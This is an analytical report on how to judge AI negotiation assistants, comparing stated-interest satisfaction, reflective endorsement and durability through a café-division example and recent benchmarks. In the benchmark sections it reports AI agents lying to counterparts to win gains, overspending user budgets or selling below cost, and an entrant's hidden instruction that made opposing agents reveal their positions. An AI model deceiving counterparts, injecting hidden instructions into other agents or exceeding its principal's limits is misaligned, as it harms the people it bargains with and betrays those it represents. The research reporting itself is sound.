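# Judging AI negotiation assistants by whether the parties would endorse the settlements they propose

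## What AI negotiation assistants do and what there is to judge

AI negotiation assistants are computer systems that help people settle disputes or strike deals. Researchers have worked on automated negotiators since the early 1990s, as the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch recalled at a summit of the Program on Negotiation (2025), a consortium of Harvard, MIT and Tufts. Most current systems run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies now sell them for real disputes and purchases, from a withheld rental deposit to a supermarket's terms with its suppliers. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as doing this job well. Getting two people to sign an agreement clearly achieves something, but it is less clear what that is.

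### Three roles

An AI mediator helps two or more parties reach an agreement without representing any of them. One example is Adri, which the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai relaunched in January 2026. Each party chats privately with Adri about what happened and what a resolution would look like. Adri summarises each chat, the parties correct their own summaries and exchange them, and Adri immediately proposes a non-binding settlement. Both parties vote on it and can see each other's votes, but the reasons they give Adri stay confidential. According to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), the process allows up to 15 proposals over seven days, costs $299 at the basic rate and, if it succeeds, ends in an electronically signed agreement. The founder, Renee Jackson, thinks it suits two-party disputes under $25,000, which people often never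 pursue.

Adri looks for overlap between the two sides' goals and does no legal analysis, Jackson explained in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*. It scores every proposal against a rubric that she and her co-founder wrote, so they have already had to decide what makes a proposal good. The first version ran with no human involved, but many testers said they would feel more comfortable with a person in the process. Dyspute.ai now sells mainly to mediation providers, whose staff can read everything and step in when a case stalls.

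An AI adviser counsels one party, who still makes every decision. *Promoting Better Dispute Decision-Making with an AI Tool Built on RPS Theory*, by the emeritus law professor John Lande, introduces RPS Coach, a free adviser that runs on ChatGPT. It prompts users to work out their goals, their options and what they still need to find out. It does not predict results or draft documents. Lande wants the parties to make good decisions, which can include deciding not to settle. Most people who take AI advice in a dispute probably use something less specialised. Lawyers in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* call their clients' use of AI ubiquitous and complain that it makes cases harder to settle, because clients arrive with unrealistic expectations and case law that is wrong or irrelevant. Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against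 relying on AI* reports that the Council has warned couples not to rely on AI for divorce decisions.

An AI delegate negotiates and agrees terms on one party's behalf. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, describe one that Walmart uses to negotiate the restocking of cheap, frequently bought items with suppliers. It works within limits that Walmart sets and closes deals without human approval. The shipping company Maersk also lets AI do the bargaining, but a human expert approves the final agreement before it binds the company, so Maersk's system is somewhere between an adviser and a delegate.

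Reliable counts of how widely AI negotiation assistants are used are scarce, and the biggest numbers come from vendors. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* reports more than 50 large corporate customers, including Walmart, with $55 billion of spending running through its software, and more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations at the manufacturer Honeywell alone. The $55 billion is spending under management, not the value of deals that an AI agreed. Still, delegates are now an ordinary business tool, at least for routine purchasing.

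AI mediators are much further behind. Frappier (2026), in *Médiation et Intelligence Artificielle*, lists five platforms, three of them French, that offer AI-assisted mediation within days for a few tens of euros. New platforms keep appearing, including one that Resolution.inc (2026) announced on December 4 for disputes among businesses, customers and AI agents. But Adri's pilot programmes only began to produce case data this year. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, a related system that decides construction disputes instead of mediating them, had not issued an award by March 2026. Quinn Emanuel (2026), a law firm, attributes this partly to the need for both sides to consent. That obstacle seems likely to persist, because one person can decide to consult an adviser or send a delegate, but two people already in a dispute must agree to use a neutral system.

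### How bargaining works

Adri is for disputes such as one in which a landlord has kept a tenant's $3,000 deposit. The tenant demands all of it back and the landlord refuses to return any of it. Those demands are their positions. Their interests are the needs or concerns that lead them to make those demands. The tenant may need money quickly for the next flat, as well as a good reference. The landlord may want the repainting paid for and no angry reviews.

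If they don't agree, they go to court. Suppose both think the tenant has an even chance of winning the full sum, and a day in court would cost each of them $500. For the tenant, court is then worth $1,500 on average, less $500, or $1,000. This is her walk-away value, which is what she can expect without an agreement and so the least she should accept. The landlord can expect to lose $1,500 plus $500, so he should pay up to $2,000 to avoid court. Any payment between $1,000 and $2,000 leaves both better off than going to court, and the range between these two walk-away values is called the bargaining range. Real walk-away values are harder to estimate. Lande's own method for lawyers adds up the expected court outcome, tangible costs such as legal fees, and intangible costs such as stress and damaged relationships, which are hard to put a dollar figure on.

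These terms also describe the lawyers' complaint about their clients' chatbots. If a chatbot persuades the tenant that her chance of winning is 90%, her walk-away value rises to $2,200, but the landlord still won't go above $2,000. That leaves no bargaining range, even though the case itself hasn't changed, and the talks end in impasse, meaning no agreement.

Impasse is the right result when no deal would leave both parties better off than their alternatives, but it can also happen when a good deal was available. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition with over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, each following instructions written by a human entrant. One entrant told an agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and because so many of its talks ended in impasse, it struggled to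 win much for itself (MIT Sloan, *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, 2026). Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautioned in discussing the results with MIT Sloan that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other behaves. A low impasse rate can therefore reflect either good mediation or a party's lack of better options.

So far the tenant and landlord are only haggling over one sum, and every dollar she gains is a dollar he loses. Both can gain if they bring in other issues that they value differently. A reference letter would take the landlord ten minutes to write and might be worth several hundred dollars to the tenant. If he writes it and she accepts a somewhat smaller payment, both are better off. Once they have made all such trades, no change can benefit one of them without hurting the other, and the settlement is Pareto-efficient. A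 Pareto-efficient settlement need not be fair. When two people divide a cake that both like, giving one of them the whole cake is Pareto-efficient too.

The vocabulary above is good for describing what a settlement gives each side, but less good for describing how people reach one, because real negotiators do not always behave this way. Textbooks usually contrast positional bargaining, where the parties trade demands and counteroffers, with interest-based negotiation, where they look for joint gains. When Lande studied 32 real legal negotiations, many fitted neither description. In eleven of them, the lawyers worked at least partly toward whatever a court would probably order or whatever was standard in similar cases, without much haggling or discussion of interests.

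### A café to divide

The rest of this report uses one invented example. Ana and Ben own a café together and are closing it. They must decide who gets the lease on the premises, the café's name, and the cash in the business. Each has divided 100 points among the three to show how much they value each one.

| | Lease | Name | Cash | Walking away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Ben | 15 | 25 | 60 | 40 |

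If Ana and Ben walk away without agreeing, the lawyers wind up the business, an outcome each of them values at 40 points. An AI mediator proposes that Ana take the lease and Ben take the name and the cash. Both sign, but a week later Ben is unhappy.

The proposal looks sensible. Ana and Ben want different things, and the mediator used that difference to find joint gains. The proposal is also Pareto-efficient, because each item went to the person who gave it more points and no remaining trade would help them both. Giving Ben the premises and Ana the name and the cash would have been a mistake, because both would have gained by swapping. Whether the mediator did well depends on which of three standards one applies.

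Stated-interest satisfaction is how well a settlement scores on the priorities that the parties gave beforehand. Here the priorities are expressed as points, and the settlement does well because Ana gets 60 and Ben 85, when either could have had 40 by walking away. Anyone with the table can check this on the day of signing without asking Ben. By this standard, his bad week matters only if it shows that he filled in the table wrongly.

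Reflective endorsement is a party's approval of a settlement after learning the relevant facts, seeing the alternatives and having time to think, free of pressure. Ben's unhappiness is evidence that he wouldn't endorse the settlement, but it isn't conclusive. He may be unhappy because the café is closing, in which case no division of it would have cheered him up, and he might still choose this one over the alternatives. Or he may have realised that he misjudged what he was giving up, and would now divide his 100 points differently. Then the settlement fails this standard for Ben, whatever it scored. Ana might still endorse it, so a settlement can meet the standard for one party but not the other.

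Endorsing a settlement also differs from being pleased with how the negotiation went, which is much easier to measure. Pactum reports that 82% of suppliers in Walmart's campaign to standardise payment terms said they preferred its software to a human negotiator. A supplier could prefer the software and still regret the terms. In early results that Michelle Vaccaro presented to the Program on Negotiation, chatbots without special instructions left their counterparts more satisfied than human negotiators did, but got worse results on the measurable terms.

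Durability is the extent to which the parties carry out a settlement and the dispute stays settled. After a week there is little evidence of it. Ben may grumble but hand over his keys, take the cash and never mention the matter again, in which case the settlement has lasted. But Ana might reopen in the old premises, where the regulars still use the old name, and Ben, who owns that name, might send her a lawyer's letter. Nobody can tell from the table of points which will happen, and asking Ben how he feels would give only a rough forecast.

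Now suppose that Ben does wish he hadn't signed, even after thinking it over with all the facts, but keeps his word. The settlement passes on stated interests and durability but fails on Ben's reflective endorsement. Suppose instead that Ben comes round completely, so that both would gladly sign again, but the landlord then sells the building to a developer who finds a way to end the lease. The settlement now passes on reflective endorsement, since both still think it was the right deal to make, but fails on durability.

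### What two signatures show

Ana and Ben are adults, and both signed the deal. Their signatures bind them and are decent evidence that each of them, at that moment, thought it better than walking away. But the signatures don't by themselves show that the mediator did its job.

But many other settlements would also have beaten walking away for both Ana and Ben, including one that gave Ana the name as well as the lease, and many ways of sharing out the cash. Two signatures therefore can't show that the mediator found a good settlement among those they would have signed. A signature also depends on what the party believes walking away is worth, which may be wrong. Suppose the tenant wrongly thinks she has one chance in five of winning in court. She would put her walk-away value at $100 and might sign for $200, when her real prospects made $1,000 the least she should take. People also sign because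 they are tired, because they have misread a clause, or because they have no intention of keeping to the terms. A settlement can be valid and accepted and still be what this field might call a hollow agreement, one that leaves out what mattered to a party or that a party does not mean to keep.

When a delegate makes the deal, there may be no signature to examine, or none from a person who has read the deal. No one at Walmart, for example, approves each restocking agreement. The AI company Anthropic has already run experiments in which its agents traded real goods for people. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while still having regard to a fair outcome. It was also considering how often an agent should check back with its user, and had explored having users sign a document that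 confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document would record the user's consent to the task, but it wouldn't settle whether the user would approve of the resulting deal or how much weight the other side's approval should get.

People testing these systems can also end up treating the signed deal as the right answer. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, the developer of an experimental service called Claudius ADR describes giving a language model the papers from twelve anonymised disputes. He prompted the model to work through the possible outcomes at trial, the probability of each, and the average result, and then asked it for a settlement figure. Every figure came within 10% of the sum on which the parties had actually settled, after months of negotiation and hours of mediation. These are impressive predictions, but the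 test measures none of the three standards because it assumes that the parties settled well. A matching figure would count as a success even if the claimant had given in late at night just to get home.

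## The case for judging by stated interests

The Claudius test compared a machine's figure with the sum the parties had signed for. A better test would compare a settlement with what the parties wanted, and the simplest way to learn this is to ask them before the bargaining starts. This standard is called stated-interest satisfaction, and most measurement in this field uses it.

People who hold this view argue first that the parties have the authority to decide what matters to them. Ben knows what the lease is worth to him, and a mediator who thinks he ought to care more about the premises, and proposes accordingly, has started making his decisions for him. Ana and Ben also write down their priorities before anyone proposes a settlement, so the mediator can't claim afterwards that its proposal was what they really wanted, and Ben can't mark it down because he has had a bad week. Because the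 priorities are numbers, anyone can use them to compare two proposals, or two mediators working on the same dispute. The other standards are slower and noisier because somebody has to go back to Ben or wait to see what happens.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about authority, which can hold even if Ben is wrong about himself, as long as nobody else is in a better position to say.

### From a library window to a scoresheet

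The distinction between what people demand and what they need is at least a century old. *Constructive Conflict*, by the management theorist Mary Parker Follett (1925), describes three ways of dealing with a conflict: domination by one side, compromise, in which each side gives something up, and integration, in which they find a solution that requires no sacrifice from either. In her example, she was in a small room in a Harvard library with another reader, who wanted the window open while she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the empty room next door, which satisfied both of them because the other reader had only wanted more air and Follett had only wanted to keep the north wind off herself. Compromising on a half-open window would have left her in a draught.

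Follett also thought haggling hides information. In a Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid women earned $8 or $9 a week, and their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could seriously expect such a large rise at once, so the employers still didn't know what the women thought they should have. Follett proposed looking for the real demand behind the stated one. She warned that people sometimes conceal their real motives and are sometimes unaware of them, which makes it harder to score a settlement against what the parties said.

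Follett's window story reached a mass audience through Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981), the handbook that made interest-based negotiation famous. *To Mary Parker Follett an Apology from a Fan* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2021) points out that the book's acknowledgements thank Follett for a story about two men quarrelling in a library. In her own account, Follett was one of the two people. Fisher and Ury told negotiators to discuss interests instead of positions, and to judge any offer against their best alternative to a deal.

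Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, added arithmetic to this approach with *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), which treats a negotiation over several issues as something the parties can score. *Interests: The Measure of Negotiation*, a 1986 article by David Lax and James Sebenius, states the conclusion in its title. It counts relationships and principles as interests, along with money, so a supporter of this standard can reply to the complaint that it gives weight only to what has a price. If Ben cares about parting from Ana on good terms, he can list that as an interest and give it points.

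### Scoring the café

The usual formula for one party's score is a weighted sum:

U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each w is the weight the party gave to an issue, and each v measures how far the party gets its way on that issue, from 0 to 1. Under the mediator's proposal, Ana gets all of the lease and none of the name or the cash, so her score is 60 × 1 + 10 × 0 + 30 × 0 = 60. Ben's is 15 × 0 + 25 × 1 + 60 × 1 = 85.

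Two common measures combine these into one number for the settlement. The joint score is their sum, 60 + 85 = 145. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two sides' gains over their walk-away values. Both walk-away values are 40, so the product is (60 − 40) × (85 − 40) = 20 × 45 = 900.

| Settlement | Ana | Ben | Joint score | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
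| Ana: lease. Ben: name, cash | 60 | 85 | 145 | 900 |
| Ana: lease, name. Ben: cash | 70 | 60 | 130 | 600 |
| Ana: lease, 40% of cash. Ben: name, 60% of cash | 72 | 61 | 133 | 672 |
| No agreement | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 |

The mediator's proposal does best on both measures. Without splitting the cash, there are eight ways to divide the three items, and only the first two in the table leave both Ana and Ben above 40. Splitting the cash allows many more divisions, but the mediator could hardly have improved on its proposal, since giving Ana about 4% of the cash would raise the Nash product only from 900 to 903.

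The two measures can disagree, though, because the joint score has a real weakness in that it depends on how many points each party divides. Suppose Ana had the same wishes but divided 1,000 points instead of 100. The first settlement would then have a joint score of 600 + 85 = 685 and the second 700 + 60 = 760, reversing their ranking. The Nash products would become 9,000 and 6,000, leaving the ranking unchanged. Nash proved in 1950 that maximising this product is the only rule that ignores such changes of scale and also meets three other conditions: it wastes no joint gains, it treats identically placed parties identically, and its choice doesn't change when someone deletes an option it had not chosen.

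Giving both parties 100 points makes the joint score usable, but only by assuming that what is at stake matters equally to both. That assumption is implausible if the café was the center of Ana's life and a side project for Ben.

The Nash product has its own problem, because it favours whoever has the better alternative. If Ana could get 55 instead of 40 by walking away, the mediator's proposal would score 5 × 45 = 225, and giving her the name as well would score 15 × 20 = 300. The café and what each of them wants from it are the same, but the "best" settlement now gives Ana more. Some people think this is right, since she needs the deal less. But using the Nash product also gives her a reason to exaggerate her alternatives to the mediator.

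A weighted sum also assumes that the name is worth 10 points to Ana whether or not she has the premises. That seems doubtful for a café, where the name and the premises are worth more together. A scorer can fix this by asking about combinations, but that takes many more questions. So anyone can compute a score from the parties' priorities, but someone still has to choose the scoring method, which those priorities don't specify.

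### Improving a deal after signing

*Post-settlement settlements* (Raiffa, 1985) proposes the most attractive practical use of these scores. The parties first reach whatever agreement they can by themselves. A third party then learns what each of them values and looks for a deal that both would prefer. If either side refuses the new deal, the original agreement stands.

Suppose Ana and Ben had negotiated the settlement in the second row of the table, in which she gets the lease and the name and he gets the cash. Both score well above 40 and might reasonably stop there. But a third party who had seen both lists would notice that Ana barely wants the name, and could propose giving it to Ben in exchange for 40% of the cash. Her score would rise from 70 to 72 and his from 60 to 61. Both gains are small, but neither Ana nor Ben was likely to spot this trade while each was trying to protect their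 claim to the cash.

People who are still bargaining have good reason to hide their priorities, because the other side could exploit them. Once they have signed a deal, they risk less by telling a neutral the truth, although Ben could still exaggerate how much he loves the name to get a bigger share of the improvement. Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a version with no third party, in which the two sides ask each other whether they can improve the deal. That is cheaper, but it again gives each side reason to hide its priorities.

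The extra step would take an AI mediator almost no work, since it may already have both sides' priorities. The veto also answers the objection that a formula would be making people's decisions for them, because the calculation only produces an offer. If Ben rejects a deal that scores higher for him, he keeps what he had, and the third party learns that his list was probably missing something.

### Benchmarks that hand out the priorities

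Researchers who test AI negotiators have adopted this standard almost unchanged, except that they assign priorities instead of asking people for them. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest for automated negotiators that has, since 2010, given each party a private scoring function of the additive kind above. A strategy called MiCRO, which neither learns nor models its opponent, beat the strongest entrants from four years of the contest by exploiting regularities in those additive scores. A high score can therefore come from the simplicity of the exercise.

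The other source is teaching, where instructors have long given students role-play cases with points attached. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces one early benchmark for language models to the "scoreable games" that Lawrence Susskind described in 1985. In a later attempt to reproduce them, the benchmark's results were sensitive to the choice of model and set-up, so small differences on any such leaderboard deserve little weight.

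The best-known early test of language models as negotiators was NegotiationArena. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) told a seller agent that an object had cost it 40 and a buyer agent that it was willing to pay 60, then had them negotiate a price. GPT-4 was the best buyer and paid 41 on average. Those scores are now out of date, but some of the behaviour has persisted. When Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) reran the games on newer models in *The Illusion of Rationality*, the opening price still closely predicted the final one, with a correlation of about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

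More recent tests separate reaching a deal from getting a good one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues published one such benchmark, *TERMS-Bench*, in May 2026. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, they had 13 language models bargain over a single price, 1,800 times each. Each agent knew its own walk-away price. Its opponent was a program whose walk-away price, urgency and temperament were hidden, and a language model only put the program's moves into words. Because the researchers had written the opponent, they knew how good a deal was available each time. Their main measure is the share of the bargaining range that the agent captured. In the deposit dispute, where the range ran from $1,000 to $2,000, an agent that settled at $1,300 on the landlord's behalf would score 70%.

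Nearly all the models reached agreement in nearly all the talks where one was possible, but they differed widely in how much of the range they captured. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement in 99.9% of these talks but captured only 52% of the range, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached agreement in 99.3% and captured 69%. The much older GPT-4o-mini captured 19%, less than a crude rule that gave up 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. Oddly, every model did worse when the opponent's messages gave honest clues to its temperament. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made them brittle. When they replaced the invented prices with the price histories of 831 Amazon products, the ranking of the models barely changed.

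These scores suit a delegate but would be wrong for a mediator. When the parties have only a price to settle, the joint score is the same at every price in the range, but the Nash product is highest at an even split. Claude Opus 4.6, at the top of the table for delegates, won about a 70–30 division when it reached a deal, while Doubao, near the bottom, had a 52–48 division. A mediator that steered people to a 70–30 division would get a Nash product of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while one that steered them to 52–48 would get 0.25, so Doubao would rank above Claude.

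The measure also depends on whether it accounts for delay. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the available gains, but they took about three rounds where an ideally rational pair would have needed 1.25. When the researchers penalised delay, the share of gains realised fell to 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the rational pair.

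Tests with several issues are closer to the café case, because an agent can create joint gains as well as claim a share. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, February 2026) used cases with fixed payoffs from an MBA negotiation course. It collected 167 sessions involving business students and more than 25,000 between language models. In a job-offer case, 23 pairs of students averaged 0.874 on a normalised measure of joint gains. GPT-5 bargaining against itself reached 0.960, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.800. When the researchers added prompts that made the models track what both sides wanted and plan each round, Opus rose to 0.903 and no model did significantly worse than the students.

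Students also negotiated directly against GPT-5. When they haggled over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60% of the gains on average. In a seven-issue hiring case, for which the students had just had special coaching, the students took 54%, a lead too small to rule out chance. The team also counted lies. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, and models that lied more than their opponents tended to capture more of the gains. This matters for anyone relying on payoffs alone, because an assigned payoff is the same whether or not the agent lied to get it.

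Vaccaro and colleagues had already used a broader score in their competition. They rated each negotiation on the value an agent claimed for itself, the value the two sides created together, the impression the agent left on its counterpart, and the number of messages it took. One entrant combined hostage-negotiation tactics with a hidden instruction that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. It was among the best at claiming value, so it would have ranked near the top if judged only by its own side's stated interests. But it was in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which lowered its overall ranking.

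AgoraBench, also from February 2026, goes furthest in basing its measure on people's views of what a good result is. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, set buyer and seller agents haggling in nine kinds of market, including monopolies and markets where traders may deceive each other. Their measure of the buyer's success, MERIT, is a weighted sum of three parts. The first is the buyer's saving as a share of the gap between the most it would pay and the seller's cost. The second is how far it pushed the price down from the seller's opening demand towards that cost. The third is how closely the goods it bought resemble the goods it wanted. To set the weights, the researchers showed pairs of negotiations to 180 people and asked which was better. The resulting weights were 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10 respectively.

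For example, a buyer might be willing to pay up to $500 for a camera that cost the seller $400, and the seller might open at $550. If they settle at $450 and the buyer gets the right camera, the three parts are 0.5, 0.67 and 1, and the score is about 2.2 out of 3. MERIT predicted people's choices better than profit alone did, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the agents feedback based on the measure also raised their scores on it, from an average of 1.16 to 1.58 for five buyer models in single-product markets. But the 180 people were onlookers judging someone else's purchase, and their average preferences set the weights for every buyer, which departs from the principle that each party is the authority on its own interests.

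### Deals an agent should refuse

A benchmark can't distinguish a good negotiator from one that always says yes if a good deal is always available. NegotiationArena's price game had this problem as Ríos and colleagues reran it, because the buyer was always willing to pay more than the object had cost the seller.

In a third of the negotiations in TERMS-Bench, no price suits both sides. The opposing program never breaks its own limit, so any agreement in these negotiations means the agent broke its limit. Twelve of the 13 models never did so, and Qwen3.6-Plus did it once in 600 attempts. That is reassuring, but these agents received their limit as a single number. In a harder version, they had to work out from costs and resale values whether a deal would be profitable. GPT-4o-mini then walked away from 66% of the talks, and nearly a third of the deals it closed lost money.

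PieArena started with 326 models and kept 13, partly by dropping those that didn't reliably walk away from a case with no bargaining range. Even among those 13, ERNIE-4.5 respected its walk-away value only 95% of the time. The leaderboard therefore covers only models that passed this screening, while a cheap shopping app may use a model that would have failed it. In the simulated freight market run by De Avila-Armenta and colleagues, a shipper automatically declines any match that would lose money and scores zero, so the tournament can't show what the agent would have done.

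The clearest evidence of harm comes from older and often smaller models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell real products, including cars, electronics and houses, with up to 30 rounds for each sale. They gave the buyer one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, any sale requires the buyer to overspend or the seller to take a loss. Qwen2.5-7B overspent its budget at an overall rate of 11.8%, and as a seller it sold below cost in almost 18.5% of cases when the buyer had the lowest budget. The better models mostly kept to their limits. Even o4-mini, which never sold below cost at any other budget, occasionally did so at the lowest one.

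A larger budget caused a different kind of failure. When buyers had money to spare, their agents tended to accept the first price that fitted the budget, and the average discount they won was almost nine percentage points smaller than at the tightest budget. Some paid more than the retail price after telling the seller what they could afford. The agents treated the user's limit as a target, although their instructions were to get the lowest price they could.

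In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the organisers told each agent its alternative to a deal. They scored an impasse at zero in price haggling and at 500 out of a possible 3,500 points in the exercises with several issues. An agent therefore scored lower if it accepted a deal worse than its alternative, but the organisers did not separately score walking away correctly. The choice of 500 also affected who did well. Friendly agents earned fewer points than others when they reached a deal, but came out ahead overall because they had fewer impasses. If an impasse had been worth 2,000 points, they might have scored lower overall.

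AgoraBench has no separate test of refusal, and MERIT makes this worse. Suppose the camera buyer pays $500, the most the camera is worth to her. She is no better off than with no deal, but she has the right camera and the price fell from $550, so the formula gives her 1.4. Failed talks evidently count for about zero. If the rules let her agent pay $510, which is over her limit, the score would still be above 1.3. Oh et al. present deal rates of 99% as an improvement, and they may be one in markets where a good deal always exists. But it would be worrying to use an agent trained on this score in a market where sometimes there is no good deal.

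### Assigned payoffs and real priorities

In all of these tests, a scorecard fully defines each party's interests, which never happens in a real dispute. If a researcher gives a simulated Ben a card that assigns the lease 15 points, then the lease is worth 15 points to him. He has no interests beyond the card and can't later discover that it was wrong, so a settlement that scores 85 for him is a good settlement.

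Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that PieArena's scoring adds up points across issues, while real users often struggle to put numbers on what they want, and what they want may depend on the context. Some people refuse certain trades altogether, such as money against safety, and no weight can represent a refusal. Priorities can also shift between the interview and the signing. Better questions at the start could reduce these problems, and a post-settlement offer gives each party one more chance to notice a mistake. But the benchmarks only measure how well an agent bargains once it has the right list of priorities, and they don't test how well it can get that list from a person.

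The real Ben wrote his own list, perhaps in ten minutes, while his business was closing. He included the lease, the name and the cash because he and Ana had to divide them, but not whether Ana could open another café in the same premises. If that turns out to matter to him more than the cash does, the settlement still scores 85, and nobody could tell from the score that anything was missing.

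## The case for judging by reflective endorsement

Suppose Ben spends a few evenings working out why the deal bothers him. He realises that he never had much use for the café's name, since he doesn't plan to open another café. He gave it 25 points because it was the only item on the list connected to the years he had put into the place. He wanted the staff and the regulars to hear from both owners that they had built the café together and were closing it by agreement. Nobody had suggested a joint statement, so he hadn't listed one. He divides his 100 points again, while Ana's stay the same.

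| | Lease | Name | Cash | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Ben, before signing | 15 | 25 | 60 | not listed |
| Ben, after reflection | 15 | 5 | 60 | 20 |

By his new list, the deal Ben signed is worth 5 + 60 = 65 to him instead of 85, while it is still worth 60 to Ana. Suppose Ana agrees to a joint statement, which takes no points from her, and also takes the name. She then gets 60 + 10 = 70 and Ben gets 60 + 20 = 80, which is better for both. If walking away is still worth 40 to each of them, the Nash product rises from 20 × 25 = 500 to 30 × 40 = 1,200.

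An AI mediator working from Ben's first list would have ruled this deal out. On that list, the statement earns no points and losing the name subtracts 25, so the better deal scores only 60 for him. More computing power wouldn't have helped, because the list was wrong. It was still reasonable for Ben to sign, since 65 beats 40. But he and Ana missed a deal that both would have preferred, and people who judge by reflective endorsement count that against the settlement, however well it scored at the time.

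### Four meanings of endorsement

Ben endorsed the deal in some sense when he signed it, so it helps to separate four things that people call endorsement.

Signing shows at most that Ben preferred the deal, at that moment, to whatever he thought would happen without it. A questionnaire at the end of the session measures his satisfaction that day. Ben might have given high marks because he was relieved to be finished and the mediator had been polite.

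Reflective endorsement is the verdict Ben gives once he has the facts and has had time to think. Idealised approval, which nobody has ever observed, is the verdict he would give if he knew everything relevant, imagined it all vividly and reasoned without mistakes.

A party's opinion of a settlement can improve with time as well as worsen. A parent might leave a custody mediation furious and realize a month later that the schedule was the best one available.

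Signatures and exit questionnaires are easy to collect, which is probably why people rely on them so much. Idealised approval is even easier to obtain, because anyone can invoke it without asking Ben anything. A mediator who overrode his wishes could always claim that a wiser Ben would have agreed. That is a good reason to insist on a verdict from Ben himself, even though somebody has to go back and ask him.

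### The argument and its weak point

The argument for this standard has three premises:

1. A settlement is for the parties, so it is good to the extent that it serves what matters to them.
2. What a party said beforehand can be wrong by that party's own lights.
3. When a party's considered verdict conflicts with their first statement, the considered verdict is the better authority on what matters to them.

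If all three are true, a settlement should answer to the parties' considered verdict.

Supporters of stated-interest satisfaction already accept the first premise. The premise is least convincing when a settlement affects people who had no part in making it, such as a couple's children or the café's staff. Under Florida's 1992 rules, mediators were to promote consideration of such people's interests. Ana and Ben could both endorse, after long reflection, a deal that cheats their employees, and neither reflective endorsement nor stated-interest satisfaction would count against it.

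The second premise includes the words "by that party's own lights" because a mediator's belief that Ben undervalues the lease doesn't show that he is mistaken. Ben's first list was wrong because he says it was and can explain why.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because a later verdict isn't automatically a better one. Ben's opinion of the deal at three in the morning, after a row with Ana, deserves less weight than the list he wrote calmly before the mediation. He may also have changed his mind without correcting a mistake. If he had wanted to open another café when he signed, and then took a job abroad, the name would have lost its value to him, but his first list would have been right when he wrote it. One way to tell whether he is correcting a mistake is to ask him what he got wrong. In the original café example, he can answer that he already had no use for the name when he signed.

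Someone who prefers stated interests can grant all this and reply that the mediator should have asked better questions at the start. That is true, but better questions are presumably the ones whose answers hold up when people think them over. Anyone who gives this reply is therefore already using the parties' considered verdict to check the interests they first listed.

### What an informed person would want

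Philosophers have long argued over whether a person's good depends on what they want now or on what they would want if they knew more. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Examples like this have persuaded many philosophers that a person's actual wants aren't enough to determine what is good for them.

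Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing a desire by repeatedly and vividly confronting it with the relevant facts. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he called a desire rational if it survived. Ben informally did something similar during his evenings at home. His wish for the name faded once he pictured owning it, but he still wanted the cash.

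In 1986, Peter Railton saw a problem with simply asking what an informed person would want. A fully informed Ben would not want to pay for a valuation of the café, because he would already know what it was worth, but the actual Ben may badly need one. Railton therefore asked what the informed Ben would want the actual Ben to want. On this view, the informed self is an adviser who knows everything and cares only about Ben's good.

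Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that it is unworkable to judge what is good for a person by what a fully informed version of them would want. To compare two lives, the informed self must know what each is like, which may require living some of them. But living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. If the informed self tried each life in turn and forgot it before starting the next, it would end up with verdicts from different points of view and no obvious way to combine them.

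Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, as Norlin (1995) explained in a review of her article. An adviser who had absorbed that much information might have become a different person, and Ben could reasonably ask why that person's preferences should count as his own.

These objections seem to me to be serious for idealised approval and much less serious for reflective endorsement.

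Ben is choosing among a few ways to close a café, the relevant facts would fit on a page, and he will still be recognisably the same person when he answers a week later. The problems with relying on reflective endorsement matter more when a settlement decides how someone will live. Two divorcing parents can't fully know what alternate weekends with their children will be like until they have had some.

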